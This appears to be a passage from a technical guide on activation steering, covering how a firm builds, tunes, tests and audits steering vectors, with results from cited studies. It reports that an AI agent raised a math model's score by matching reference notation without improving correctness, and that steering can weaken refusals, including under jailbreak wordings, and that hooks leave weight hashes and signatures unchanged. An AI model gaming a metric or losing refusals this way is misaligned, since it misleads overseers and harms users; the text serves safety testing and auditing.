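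The firm should also score the skill itself, not just how the answers look. In *Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent edited a small mathematics model to raise its score on differential equations, which measured how closely an answer's notation matched a reference. The score rose by 24 to 32 per cent on one type of equation and roughly doubled on another, but the share of correct solutions didn't change. The model had only learned to write its formulas the way the references did. On an emotion classification task, where the score did measure correctness, the same approach improved the model's answers.

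Suppose a firm urgently needs to correct a model that promises refunds to anyone who asks firmly enough. If the behaviour began with a recent update, the quickest fix is to reload the previous checkpoint. If the model has always done it, the firm can add an instruction to the prompt within minutes, then prepare a hook or a weight edit. Combining the prompt with one of these may well work better than using either alone. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues tested their method on instructions to write sexist answers, models complied 57.9 per cent of the time without protection, 30.2 per cent with a fairness prompt, 24.3 per cent with a weight edit and 11.9 per cent with both.

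A vector built quickly from that morning's complaints may fail when customers word their demands differently, as single-layer steering did on Llama, so the firm should test it on other phrasings and on long conversations. Meanwhile, it can fine-tune the model to handle refunds correctly. It should test the fine-tuned model with the hook and the extra instruction switched off, because they could produce correct answers even if the training hadn't worked.

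## Building and setting an activation intervention

Suppose the firm has asked for short answers in the prompt, but its model keeps reverting to long ones, so the firm decides to build a steering vector. Computing the vector takes only a few lines of code, and most of the work is in choosing the examples, the layer and the strength. A bad choice can produce a vector that has no effect, works for only one kind of question or makes the model's output incoherent.

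### Deciding what to measure

The firm can measure length by counting tokens, but a model can shorten an answer by leaving out what the customer asked for. So for each test question, the firm should list the facts a good answer must contain, such as the deadline and the fee, and count how many appear in the model's answer.

The evaluation also has to check that the text is readable. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, scored fluency separately from the target behaviour, because strong steering often produces nonsense and a judge can mistake nonsense for the behaviour. Token counts can also be misleading, since a broken-off fragment counts as a short answer, and a model that repeats one sentence until it reaches the token limit produces a very long answer with little in it.

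Honesty takes more preparation. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave a model a role and a past failure, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and had the affected user ask about it. Each scenario listed what the model had to disclose, so omissions counted as dishonesty. A second language model scored honesty and coherence separately from 0 to 100.

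### Writing the contrasting examples

The vector comes from pairs of examples that differ in the behaviour and, as with the smile vector, includes any other regular difference within the pairs. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs "Draft a professional email summarizing quarterly performance" with "Text a friend about how the quarter went" for formality. The requested messages also differ in medium, reader and probably length, so a formality vector built from such pairs might also shorten answers.

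*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) points out that contrasting two answers to the same input reduces this problem. Hundia and colleagues gave their model each question twice, with opposite standing instructions, and let it write both answers. For two of their three kinds of vector, they then removed the instructions and collected activations on the question and answer alone. The firm could do the same with "answer in two sentences" and "answer in detail". Hundia and colleagues had first tried having another model rewrite existing answers, but that method was a poor fit for the behaviours they were studying.

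According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, researchers often prefer multiple-choice pairs because they are easy to make symmetrical and to score. They are poorly suited to steering answer length, since a one-letter answer is always short. Even for other behaviours, vectors built from multiple-choice answers transferred only partly to free text in earlier work, as Hundia and colleagues note.

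Herbster and colleagues used 50 training scenarios for honesty, and Hundia and colleagues used 128 pairs for each free-text behaviour. More examples seem to help. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that vectors from small sets worked best at low strengths, while vectors from larger sets kept improving as the strength increased, and it recommends collecting more pairs rather than more extreme ones.

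### From examples to a vector

At layer $\ell$, let $a_i^{\text{short}}$ and $a_i^{\text{long}}$ be the activations for the two answers in pair $i$. The steering vector is their average difference:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^{\text{short}} - a_i^{\text{long}}\right)$$

Averaging cancels differences that vary from pair to pair. Suppose one pair has activations $(1, 3)$ and $(5, 4)$, and another has $(3, 1)$ and $(7, 0)$. The differences are $(-4, -1)$ and $(-4, 1)$, and their average is $(-4, 0)$. The second coordinate drops out because it didn't change consistently with length.

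The difference of means has the best record of the methods for getting a direction. Wehner and colleagues found seven papers that compared it with alternatives such as linear probes and principal component analysis (PCA), and it did best in six. Herbster and colleagues used logistic regression, a linear classifier, mainly because it also gives a threshold for deciding when to steer. Its direction was nearly the same as the difference of means in three of their four combinations of model and trait, with average cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.99. In the fourth, honesty on Qwen3.6-27B, the two classes overlapped more and the similarity was 0.80.

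An answer has many tokens, so the firm must also decide which activations to collect. Hundia and colleagues compared three choices on five behaviours and three models with 8 to 9 billion weights each. For each choice, they picked promising layers using a score that takes little compute, explained below. The table shows the median share of the best layer's improvement that those layers achieved across models and behaviours.

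| Where they read the activations | Layer with the highest score | Best of the three highest-scoring layers |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the answer's tokens | 89% | 100% |
| Last token before the answer | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of the answer | 33% | 90% |

Vectors from the answer's last token were also the least effective for steering overall. They look especially unpromising for controlling length, because short and long answers have both just ended at that point. Averaging over all the answer's tokens is a sensible default.

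### Prompts for choosing and prompts for testing

The firm needs three separate sets of questions: one to compute the vector, one to choose the settings and one to test the result. Hundia and colleagues split theirs into 128, 32 and 32. If someone tries a hundred settings and reports the best score on the same questions, that score is partly luck. Herbster and colleagues appear to have chosen their settings and reported their scores on the same 112 honesty scenarios, so those scores are probably slightly too high. They also tested the chosen settings on other tasks, which is better evidence.

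The test questions should give the model a chance to show the behaviour without naming it, a rule from *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026). For the firm, that means questions that normally get long answers and don't contain words like "briefly". The same study accepted a set of prompts only if steering changed the intended behaviour by at least 1.5 times the largest side effect in a trial run.

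Some test questions should also differ from the training examples. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors* used 50 held-out prompts, including new topics and genres. If the firm's vector shortens replies to "Explain my bill" but not to a rambling complaint about the same bill, it has probably captured something about the wording of the training questions. In that case, using more varied training pairs is a better remedy than increasing the vector's strength.

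### Choosing the layer

The straightforward method is to try every layer at several strengths. Hundia and colleagues did this with 22 layers and five strengths, which takes 110 runs per behaviour. They then tested a shortcut that uses only the activations already collected for the vector. At each layer, they measured how far along the steering direction each activation lay and computed

$$d' = \frac{|\text{mean}_{\text{short}} - \text{mean}_{\text{long}}|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{var}_{\text{short}} + \text{var}_{\text{long}})}}$$

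$d'$ is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by their typical spread. Suppose that at one layer the averages are 2 and 6 and the standard deviation is 1, so $d' = 4$. At another layer, the averages are 3 and 9 and the standard deviation is 3, so $d' = 2$. The second layer has the wider gap, but its groups overlap more.

Trying only the three layers with the highest $d'$ takes 15 runs instead of 110, and it found nearly all the available improvement, as the table above shows. There were exceptions, such as one behaviour on Llama-3.1-8B for which the best of the three layers raised the score from 0.23 to 0.50, while the best layer overall raised it to 0.76. If the three chosen layers have little effect, the firm should run the full sweep before giving up.

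*What Can We Actually Steer?* concludes, by contrast, that measures of separation predict steering success poorly. The two findings may be compatible. The paper's test of dataset size used the raw difference between activations, which shrank as steering improved, whereas $d'$ accounts for spread as well. Hundia and colleagues also used $d'$ to rank layers for one behaviour, which is easier than predicting which behaviours will respond to steering at all.

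Settings don't carry over between models. Herbster and colleagues got the best results at layers 26 and 29 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, but at layer 32 of 64 in Qwen3.6-27B. Very early and very late layers responded poorly in both models, so an effect that stays flat across all strengths often means the layer is wrong.

### One layer or many

Instead of picking one layer, an operator can spread the steering over several. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, set the strength at layer $\ell$ with a bell curve:

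$$\alpha_\ell = \exp\left(-\frac{(\ell-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

With the centre $\mu$ at layer 16 and a width $\sigma$ of 4, the strength is 1 at layer 16, 0.61 at layers 12 and 20, and 0.14 at layers 8 and 24.

Góral and colleagues tested this on MASK, a benchmark that measures honesty separately from knowledge. The model answers a neutrally worded question, to establish what it believes, and then responds under pressure to say something false. The test is whether the two answers agree. They used a quarter of the benchmark to choose the settings, then reported honesty scores on the whole benchmark, including that quarter.

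| Model | No steering | One layer | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8 | 33.3 | 38.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.1 | 31.4 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.0 | 29.3 | 31.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 28.2 | 28.2 | 34.7 |

The bell curve did best on six of the seven models. The exception was Mistral, where steering one layer did best by almost eight points. On two Qwen models, steering one layer made the model less honest than no steering.

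More total steering might explain some of this, so Góral and colleagues also compared ways of distributing the same total across layers. On Llama 3.1 8B, the bell curve scored 38.0, random strengths 27.6, equal strengths 24.3 and a block of layers around the best single one 11.9. The order was similar on Qwen 2.5 7B, but the scores were closer together, from 23.9 to 33.9. This is decent evidence that placement matters. But the equal-total test left out the single-layer method, so weaker steering could still explain part of that method's lower score. The main results also include only honesty scores, which don't measure whether the answers became less useful.

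For shorter answers, the firm could start by steering at one layer, which leaves fewer settings to get wrong. If the effect is weak even at the best layer, or if strengthening it damages the text before the effect is strong enough, the firm could try steering at several layers.

### Which tokens to steer

A hook can change activations at every token of the prompt and answer, or only at the answer's tokens. Herbster and colleagues tried both on Llama-3.3-70B, which was instructed to hide its failures. Adding a vector at every token raised honesty from 24 without steering to 75, with coherence at 89. Adding it only at the answer's tokens raised honesty to 38, with coherence at 91.

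They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the instruction to deceive before the answer begins. The firm's prompts contain no instruction to be long-winded, so the firm may gain less from steering them. Steering only the answer also leaves the cached keys and values for the prompt unchanged, so they are easier to share between customers. Within the answer, steering at every step is better than steering only at the first token, because Wehner and colleagues report that the effect fades as generation continues.

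### Adding, projecting or scaling

The firm can add the vector, project the "long answer" direction out, or scale the component that is already there. Projection suits a behaviour that the firm wants to remove, and it has no strength to set if it is complete, but it can't push past zero. Scaling by a factor $s$ is the graded projection described earlier, with $\alpha = 1 - s$:

$$h' = h + (s-1)\,d\,(d \cdot h)$$

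If $d \cdot h = 0$, scaling leaves $h$ unchanged for every $s$. Suppose $d = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ is a direction for some behaviour. Doubling the component along $d$ turns $(3, 4, 12)$ into $(6, 8, 12)$, but leaves $(-4, 3, 12)$ unchanged because it has no such component. Adding $2d$ to that second activation gives $(-2.8, 4.6, 12)$. Scaling can therefore strengthen a tendency that the prompt has already produced, but it can't create one when the activation has no component along $d$. Real activations rarely have a component of exactly zero, but using a large factor to amplify a tiny one still doesn't solve the problem, because the component's value is more or less accidental. If it is negative, the activation moves the wrong way.

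Glass and colleagues' brevity edit worked by scaling the "brief" component. Their test prompts all asked for brief summaries, so the model probably already had some of that component to amplify. The firm might see a much smaller effect on ordinary questions.

Published comparisons conflict on which operation is best. Wehner and colleagues cite one paper in which projection worked better than scaling, which worked better than addition, and another in which addition steered more strongly than projection but damaged the model's abilities more. Addition is the most common choice and can push a model in either direction, so the firm may as well start with it.

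### Sweeping the strength

The firm should write down how it will choose a setting before it runs the sweep. Herbster and colleagues chose the setting with the highest honesty among those that kept at least 90 per cent of the normal model's coherence. Hundia and colleagues kept only strengths at which more than 28 of 32 answers were reasonably fluent.

Suppose the firm wants the shortest answers that keep at least 90 per cent of the facts the unsteered model gives, with at least 38 of 40 answers fluent. All the numbers in this sweep are invented.

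| Strength | Average tokens | Required facts present | Fluent answers out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 95% | 40 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 95% | 40 |
| 1 | 105 | 93% | 40 |
| 1.5 | 78 | 90% | 39 |
| 2 | 52 | 71% | 38 |
| 3 | 210 | 38% | 17 |

The unsteered model gives 95 per cent of the facts, so the minimum is 85.5 per cent. Strength 2 passes on fluency but fails on facts, which leaves 1.5. At strength 3 the answers get longer again because the model repeats itself. Herbster and colleagues saw something similar when they steered towards compassion, with strong addition raising the average answer from about 360 tokens to about 1,000.

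The drop between 1.5 and 2 is steep, so the firm should try 1.25 and 1.75 before choosing a strength. If 1.75 works badly, it might prefer 1.25, since real questions will vary more than these forty. It then runs the chosen strength once on the test questions. If the answers average 85 tokens, the setting works reasonably well. If they average 150, the firm needs better examples or another layer, and a fresh set of test questions for the next attempt.

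### How strong steering makes a model miss facts

A steered model can write fluently and still fail to use information in the prompt. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) give an example in which the prompt includes the price of a pizza, but the steered model replies that no price was given. They trace this failure to attention, at least for steering that adds a vector $r$ to the attention queries instead of the residual stream.

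An attention head gives token $j$ the score $q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{n}$, where $q$ is the current token's query, $k_j$ is token $j$'s key, and $n$ is the dimension of these vectors. Adding $\lambda r$ to the query changes the score by $\lambda\, r \cdot k_j/\sqrt{n}$. The softmax cancels any change that is the same for every token, so the steering can work only by raising some tokens' scores relative to others. This may reduce attention to tokens that the model needs. For example, if a price has a score of 2 and a filler word has 0, the head gives them 88 and 12 per cent of its attention. If steering adds 2 to the filler word's score alone, each gets 50 per cent.

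Luo and colleagues' remedy, key-orthogonal projection, removes part of the steering vector $r$. On ordinary tasks, they record which tokens receive most of each head's attention and how those tokens' keys differ from the keys of other tokens. They then project the main directions of difference out of $r$, but only in the 20% of heads where steering would disturb attention most.

On Llama 3.1 8B, plain query steering raised a truthfulness score from 46.1 to 66.1 but cut the average on four tests of general ability from 59.6 to 26.6. With the projection, truthfulness was 65.9 and the average was 55.5. Luo and colleagues report that the projection retained over 95 per cent of the steering effect. When the effect is measured as the gain over the unsteered model, the projection retained between 94 and 111 per cent of it on the four behaviours they tested.

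Plain steering looks worse in this comparison than it would in careful use. Luo and colleagues chose each strength only for its effect on the target behaviour and applied the competing vectors at every layer. A firm that sets a minimum for useful answers would choose a lower strength and lose fewer of them. The projection applies only to query steering, so the firm can't use it unchanged on a vector in the residual stream.

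The finding about long prompts is more directly useful. In 16,000-token prompts, the model found a planted piece of information 97.8 per cent of the time without steering, 72.6 per cent with plain query steering and 88.2 per cent with the projection. At 1,000 tokens, all three rates were above 99 per cent. If customers paste in long contracts, the firm should include some in its validation questions.

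### Always on or triggered

An always-on intervention is easier to test, but it also acts on questions that don't need it. In the earlier example, the component along the "long answer" direction is about 6 before a long answer and 2 before a short one. Adding a vector that lowers the component by 4 brings it to about 2 before a long answer, as intended, but to about −2 before a short one, a value the model may never produce by itself. A triggered hook avoids this by acting only when the component is above a threshold, here 4.

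| Component before | Always subtract 4 | Above 4, set to 2 | Above 4, mirror across 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |

Mirroring only slightly moves an activation that is barely over the threshold. Herbster and colleagues compared versions of all three operations, applied token by token. The table shows their results for honesty on Llama-3.3-70B, with general knowledge measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

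| Method | Honesty in their scenarios | Honesty on MASK | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 53.6% | 82.2% |
| Always add | 75 | 77.1% | about 69% |
| Set to a target, if triggered | 77 | 81.2% | 65.8% |
| Mirror, if triggered | 62 | 75.5% | 78.9% |

All three steered settings had passed the coherence rule, so that rule didn't protect the model's knowledge. A trigger alone didn't protect it either, since setting activations to a target lost more of it than steering all the time. Herbster and colleagues explain that ordinary exam questions produced activations on the "dishonest" side of the threshold or close to it, so the hook fired when nothing was wrong. The target was also extreme, at 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest answer, though this is less extreme than it sounds because averages over whole answers vary less than single tokens do. Mirroring did less harm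 because the activations from exam questions lay near the threshold.

Triggers did limit repetition. In ten-turn conversations with compassion steering, constant addition raised the share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer from about 4 to 18 per cent by the ninth turn. Mirroring kept that share stable, a difference that a test with single questions would have missed.

The firm could build a trigger from the same activations as its vector, but it should check that the trigger works on free text. Hundia and colleagues tested how well an answer's position along the steering direction predicted whether it had the target behaviour. With multiple-choice answers, this worked almost perfectly for three behaviours and hardly at all for two, and the results with free text were inconsistent. If the trigger misses long answers, the vector will seem too weak, but raising its strength won't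 help. If the trigger fires too often, it will make answers worse on questions that have nothing to do with length.

Speed isn't a reason to avoid a trigger. Herbster and colleagues measured about 61 milliseconds per token with and without steering, though they tested only one request at a time. For the firm, always-on addition is a reasonable start. If the sweep shows that naturally short answers lose facts, a trigger is the next thing to try.

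### Freezing the result

Once the settings pass the test, the firm should save them with the vector in one file, give it a version number and stop changing it. The size of the shift depends on both the strength and the vector's length. At strength 1.5, a vector of length 4 produces a shift of 6, but the same vector rescaled to length 1 produces a shift of 1.5. The file therefore needs the vector as used, along with the strength, layer, token positions and operation. For a triggered hook, it also needs the threshold and any target.

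The file should also identify the model, because a new checkpoint may respond differently, although it won't always. Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which lowered its MASK honesty from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. The vector from the original model still raised the fine-tuned model's score to 79.4 per cent with a target and 74.6 per cent with mirroring. This result is encouraging for a firm that updates its model often, but it comes from one model and one round of fine-tuning. After each update, the firm should rerun its test questions and give any changed settings a new version number.

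## Testing for side effects

The firm's sweep checked that shorter answers kept the required facts and stayed fluent, but not whether the vector changes how the model handles a dangerous request, a question in Spanish or the eighth turn of a conversation. Steering towards one behaviour usually shifts others too and, like fine-tuning, can make a model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.

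### How a push in one direction spreads

Side effects arise partly because directions overlap. Take the unit vectors $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0.3, 0.954)$, whose cosine is 0.3. Projecting out $a$ turns $b$ into $(0, 0.954)$, which removes $0.3^2$, or 9 per cent, of its squared length. Addition has a larger side effect than that figure suggests. If $a$ is the "long answer" direction and $b$ is associated with giving warnings, subtracting $4a$ from an activation also lowers its component along $b$ by $4 \times 0.3 = 1.2$.

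Perpendicular directions can still interact, because the later layers aren't linear. Suppose a neuron outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + y - 3)$, where $x$ and $y$ are an activation's components along two perpendicular directions. When $x = 0$, the output is 0 whether $y$ is 1 or 2. If steering raises $x$ to 2, the output is 0 for $y = 1$ and 1 for $y = 2$. The output now depends on which of these values $y$ has, even though the steering didn't change $y$.

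A strong intervention can also move activations outside the range that later layers learned to handle. For example, adding a perpendicular vector half as long as the activation makes the activation 12 per cent longer and turns it by 27 degrees.

### What changes along with the target

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* measured side effects for 67 behaviours on Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers steered one behaviour at a time, at five strengths that kept the text readable, and a judge model scored every answer for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. Steering each behaviour significantly changed about 22 to 33 others. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points across the full range of strengths, while random vectors changed scores by about 0.007 points.

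The firm's choice of behaviour is unlucky because pushing a model towards terseness tends to reduce its initiative and the depth of its explanations. A single trade-off, between elaborate and terse answers, explained about 64 per cent of the variation in side effects. The judge's scores didn't simply reflect length, which accounted for at most 19 per cent of the measured effects. But the judge is a weak point of the study because blind human ratings reproduced its ordering on only four of the fifteen main behaviours.

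Cosine similarity between vectors predicted these effects poorly, explaining at most 19 per cent of their variation. One reason is that cosine similarity is symmetric, while side effects often aren't. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

A better forecast estimates how the vector changes later activations. The researchers fitted a matrix $W$ to predict later activations from earlier ones, using only unsteered text, and trained a linear probe $r_j$ for each behaviour. The predicted side effect of a vector $v$ on behaviour $j$ is $r_j \cdot Wv$. For the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, this method got the direction right 68 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common direction. That is accurate enough to help the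 firm choose which extra tests to run, but not to replace them.

### Weaker refusals from harmless steering

The most worrying side effect for an operator is a loss of refusal. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, tested for it with JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests in ten categories. The unsteered models refused all of them. The researchers steered each of several models with 1,000 random vectors, and also steered Llama-3.1-8B with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder. They chose strengths that mostly preserved general ability. Llama lost less than 1 per cent of its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

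*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested steering vectors with ordinary commercial purposes. One vector made models produce valid JSON, a structured data format, and another made them refuse fewer harmless requests. The researchers then sent the models 400 undisguised harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark.

| Model | What the steering was for | Benchmark | Harmful answers, unsteered | Steered |
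|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Nothing (random vectors) | JailbreakBench | 0% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Nothing (random vectors) | JailbreakBench | 0% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Single autoencoder features | JailbreakBench | 0% | 4.6% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | JSON output | HarmBench | 0% | 11.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Fewer refusals of harmless requests | HarmBench | 2% | 38.5% |

The last result is the least surprising, since that vector was meant to reduce refusals. The JSON result matters more to the firm, because output format has no obvious connection to safety. Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the model's predictions most in the first few tokens, where a model normally begins either a refusal or an answer. Starting with an opening bracket may make the model less likely to begin a refusal such as "I'm sorry".

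The figures here come from the February 2026 revision of a paper that Korznikov and colleagues first published in September 2025 with higher figures. In the revision, 817 of the 1,000 features led to at least one harmful answer and 353 led to at least five. The earlier version gave 668 instead of 353, and a caption in the revision still does. Many of these features represented harmless concepts such as brand identity. A feature that broke one refusal usually left most others intact, so a handful of test requests can easily miss the problem. A judge model identified the harmful answers, and human checks found that it was right about 94 per cent of the answers it called harmful.

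*Forecasting Side Effects* found that random vectors had a tiny effect, which seems to conflict with these results. The difference may be because that study averaged over mostly ordinary prompts, which can hide a few failures to refuse, and set the vectors' strengths differently.

The usual steering vectors, built from average differences between contrasting examples, have the same problem. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested such vectors on six models from the Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families, with 3 to 32 billion weights. On plain harmful requests, steering usually changed the share of harmful answers by less than 15 percentage points, though a "self-awareness" vector raised it from 4 to 42 per cent on Qwen2.5-14B. When the requests also used simple jailbreaks (wordings meant to get round refusals), steering raised the share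 by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the vector.

Some of the vectors that strengthened refusals also made the model refuse harmless requests, so stronger refusal isn't always better. *PatchBench* (2026) likewise found that constantly steering a model towards refusal noticeably worsened its answers to harmless prompts.

### Whether the refusal direction explains it

Li and colleagues attribute the effect to overlap with a "refusal direction", the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests. In one jailbreak setting, a vector's cosine similarity with this direction explained at least 85 per cent of the variation in its effect on safety in five of the six models, but only 2 per cent in the smallest. Judging from the reported statistics, the analysis used only about nine vectors per model, so the relationship may not hold for a wider range of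 behaviours.

Other evidence suggests that overlap with the refusal direction doesn't fully explain these side effects. Korznikov and colleagues found that their harmful features had almost no overlap with it, and *Forecasting Side Effects* found that the overlap didn't predict the change in refusals. Even in Li and colleagues' audit, removing the overlapping part from each vector reduced the average disturbance by only 11 to 25 per cent.

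In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) later tried to find the damaging part of each steering vector by training instead of assuming what it was. They learned one direction to remove from each vector, with limits on how much the removal could change the intended effect or increase false refusals. The table shows the average percentage of harmful requests, including jailbreaks, that got a harmful answer.

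| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Refusal direction removed from the vector | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

This is encouraging because much of the harm to safety seems to be separable from the wanted effect. But Li and Kasneci chose three behaviours that respond especially well to steering, and answer length wasn't one of them. The firm could try the method if its vector fails a safety test. It shouldn't skip the test just because its vector has a low cosine with the refusal direction.

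### Fine-tuning has side effects too

Fine-tuning can also have side effects, so the firm would not necessarily avoid them by fine-tuning instead. Xiong and colleagues cite 2023 work in which Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can weaken a model's refusals. Narrow training data can do broader damage. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models then misbehaved on unrelated subjects, an effect the researchers named emergent misalignment.

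Training meant to make a model safer can have the opposite effect. Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and rewards it for making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Suppose their probabilities fall from 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.1 and 0.01. The preferred answer is then ten times as likely as the rejected one, up from 1.5 times, but the combined probability of all other answers has risen from 0.5 to 0.89. Xiong and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Razin and colleagues in which probability moved to answers with the opposite meaning, even when the model was being trained to refuse unsafe prompts.

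Herbster and colleagues saw side effects of both methods. Narrow fine-tuning made a model less honest, and some ways of steering Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty reduced its general ability. These results can't show which method is safer, because the two changes had different purposes and the researchers looked for different kinds of damage.

The firm can make a fairer comparison itself by adjusting the hook and a LoRA adapter until both give answers of about 85 tokens, then running the same tests on each, on the unmodified model, and on the unmodified model with "answer in two sentences" in the prompt. Matching the length matters because a weaker change usually looks safer.

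### A test plan

Xiong and colleagues recommend testing a model with and without steering before release, and again whenever the vector, layer or strength changes. They don't say how large a regression should block a release. The limits below are suggestions, and the firm should set its own before it sees any results.

| Test | What to run | Stop deployment if |
|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour | New questions in customers' own wording | Answers miss the length target or lose too many required facts |
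| General capability | MMLU, the firm's own tasks and documents as long as those customers paste in | A score falls by more than two points, and does so again on a repeat |
| Harmful requests | Several hundred from a public benchmark, both plain and with its standard jailbreak wordings | The steered model gives more harmful answers than the unsteered one, beyond chance |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | XSTest, a set written for this purpose | False refusals rise beyond chance |
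| Honesty | MASK, and questions where the firm knows what an honest answer must disclose | Honesty falls beyond chance, or required disclosures go missing more often |
| Other languages | The target, refusal and honesty tests in every language customers use | The model breaks any of these limits in that language |
| Long conversations | Five to ten turns with a simulated customer | Later turns break a limit, or repetition clearly exceeds the unsteered model's |

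A good score on one test does not rule out damage that another test would show. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B kept almost all its MMLU accuracy but complied with some requests it would normally refuse. Herbster and colleagues chose settings that kept the text coherent, but some of those settings still reduced general ability.

The language test needs to check refusals as well as reply length. In one of Korznikov and colleagues' examples, steering with a Portuguese feature made the model reply in Portuguese, as intended, but also answer a request it had refused without steering. A vector built from English examples may also have too weak or too strong an effect in another language. If the model fails the test in only one language, the firm can leave the hook off for customers who use that language.

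In long conversations, Herbster and colleagues tracked how often a model reused sentences or four-word sequences from earlier turns. Both kinds of reuse increase as a conversation gets longer, even without steering, so the firm has to compare each turn with the same turn of an unsteered conversation.

#### How many harmful requests are enough

If steering makes a model comply with 4.6 per cent of harmful requests, a random sample of ten requests has a 62 per cent chance of containing no failures. With 100 requests, that chance falls to about 1 per cent. Even if the model refuses all 400 requests in a test, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.75 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

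The firm should send each request to both versions of the model and count the requests where the outcome changes. Suppose that out of 400 requests, 13 get a harmful answer only with steering and one gets a harmful answer only without it. If steering made no difference, each of these 14 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this bad for steering would happen about once in a thousand tests. That result should stop the deployment. If the split were five to one instead, one at least that bad would happen by chance about 11 per cent of the time, so the firm should test more requests before deciding.

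A single request is reason enough to stop if the steered model repeatedly answers it with usable instructions for something seriously dangerous and the unsteered model reliably refuses it.

#### Random vectors as a control

When a test fails, the firm needs to know whether the "short answer" direction caused the damage or whether adding any vector of that length would have done the same. It can find out by repeating the test with several random vectors of the same length, added at the same layer and token positions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and the "short answer" direction typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, so the repeated tests show the effect of an equally large change that barely overlaps with that direction.

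If the random vectors cause as much harm as the firm's own, the strength is probably too high for that layer. If they cause much less, the direction is more likely the problem, and the firm should look for unwanted differences in its contrasting examples.

A projection needs a different control. Projecting out a random direction usually removes very little of an activation, so it would look harmless even if larger changes would do harm. The firm should instead measure how much its projection changes each activation and add a random vector of that length.

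After any fix, the firm has to rerun the whole test plan, replacing any requests it used to choose the fix with new ones. If random vectors of the same size as the intervention also break refusals, the size of the change may explain the failure. The failure still counts, because customers will still receive the harmful answers.

### Harm before the hook comes off

Making an intervention or edit easy to remove shortens the time that a known problem lasts, but it doesn't help people who already received a bad answer or were harmed by what someone did with one. Most of the delay may also come before anyone notices the problem. If a firm takes nine days to notice that its model has been answering dangerous requests, the difference between a minute to detach a hook and an hour to reload a checkpoint matters little.

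The firm should first turn the hook on for a small share of customers and review a sample of their conversations, including every reply to a request that looks harmful. It should decide in advance who can switch the hook off and which findings require them to do so without waiting for a meeting.

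## Recording and auditing what was changed

Suppose a customer complains in March about an answer the model gave in November. To investigate, the firm needs to know which weights it was running that day, whether the hook was on for that customer, and at what strength. Unlike a weight edit, a hook leaves no evidence in the model file, so the firm may be unable to reconstruct the settings if nobody recorded them at the time.

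### What each change leaves behind

The quickest way to check whether a weight file has changed is to compare its hash with one recorded earlier. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing a single weight gives a completely different result. The comparison doesn't show how much the file changed or why. Saving the same weights in another format also changes the hash, even though the model computes the same thing.

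The publisher computes the file's hash and signs it with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature against the file. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key approved exactly these bytes, but it doesn't cover the program that loads them. If the firm downloads a signed checkpoint and attaches its hook, the signature remains valid even though every customer gets steered answers.

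| Change | Hash of the weight file | Publisher's signature | What subtracting the original weights shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | New | Doesn't match | Changes usually spread over many directions |
| Merged LoRA adapter | New | Doesn't match | A low-rank difference, blurred by rounding |
| Projection stored in the weights | New | Doesn't match | One direction removed from each edited matrix |
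| Unmerged LoRA adapter | Same | Still valid | Nothing |
| Hook | Same | Still valid | Nothing |
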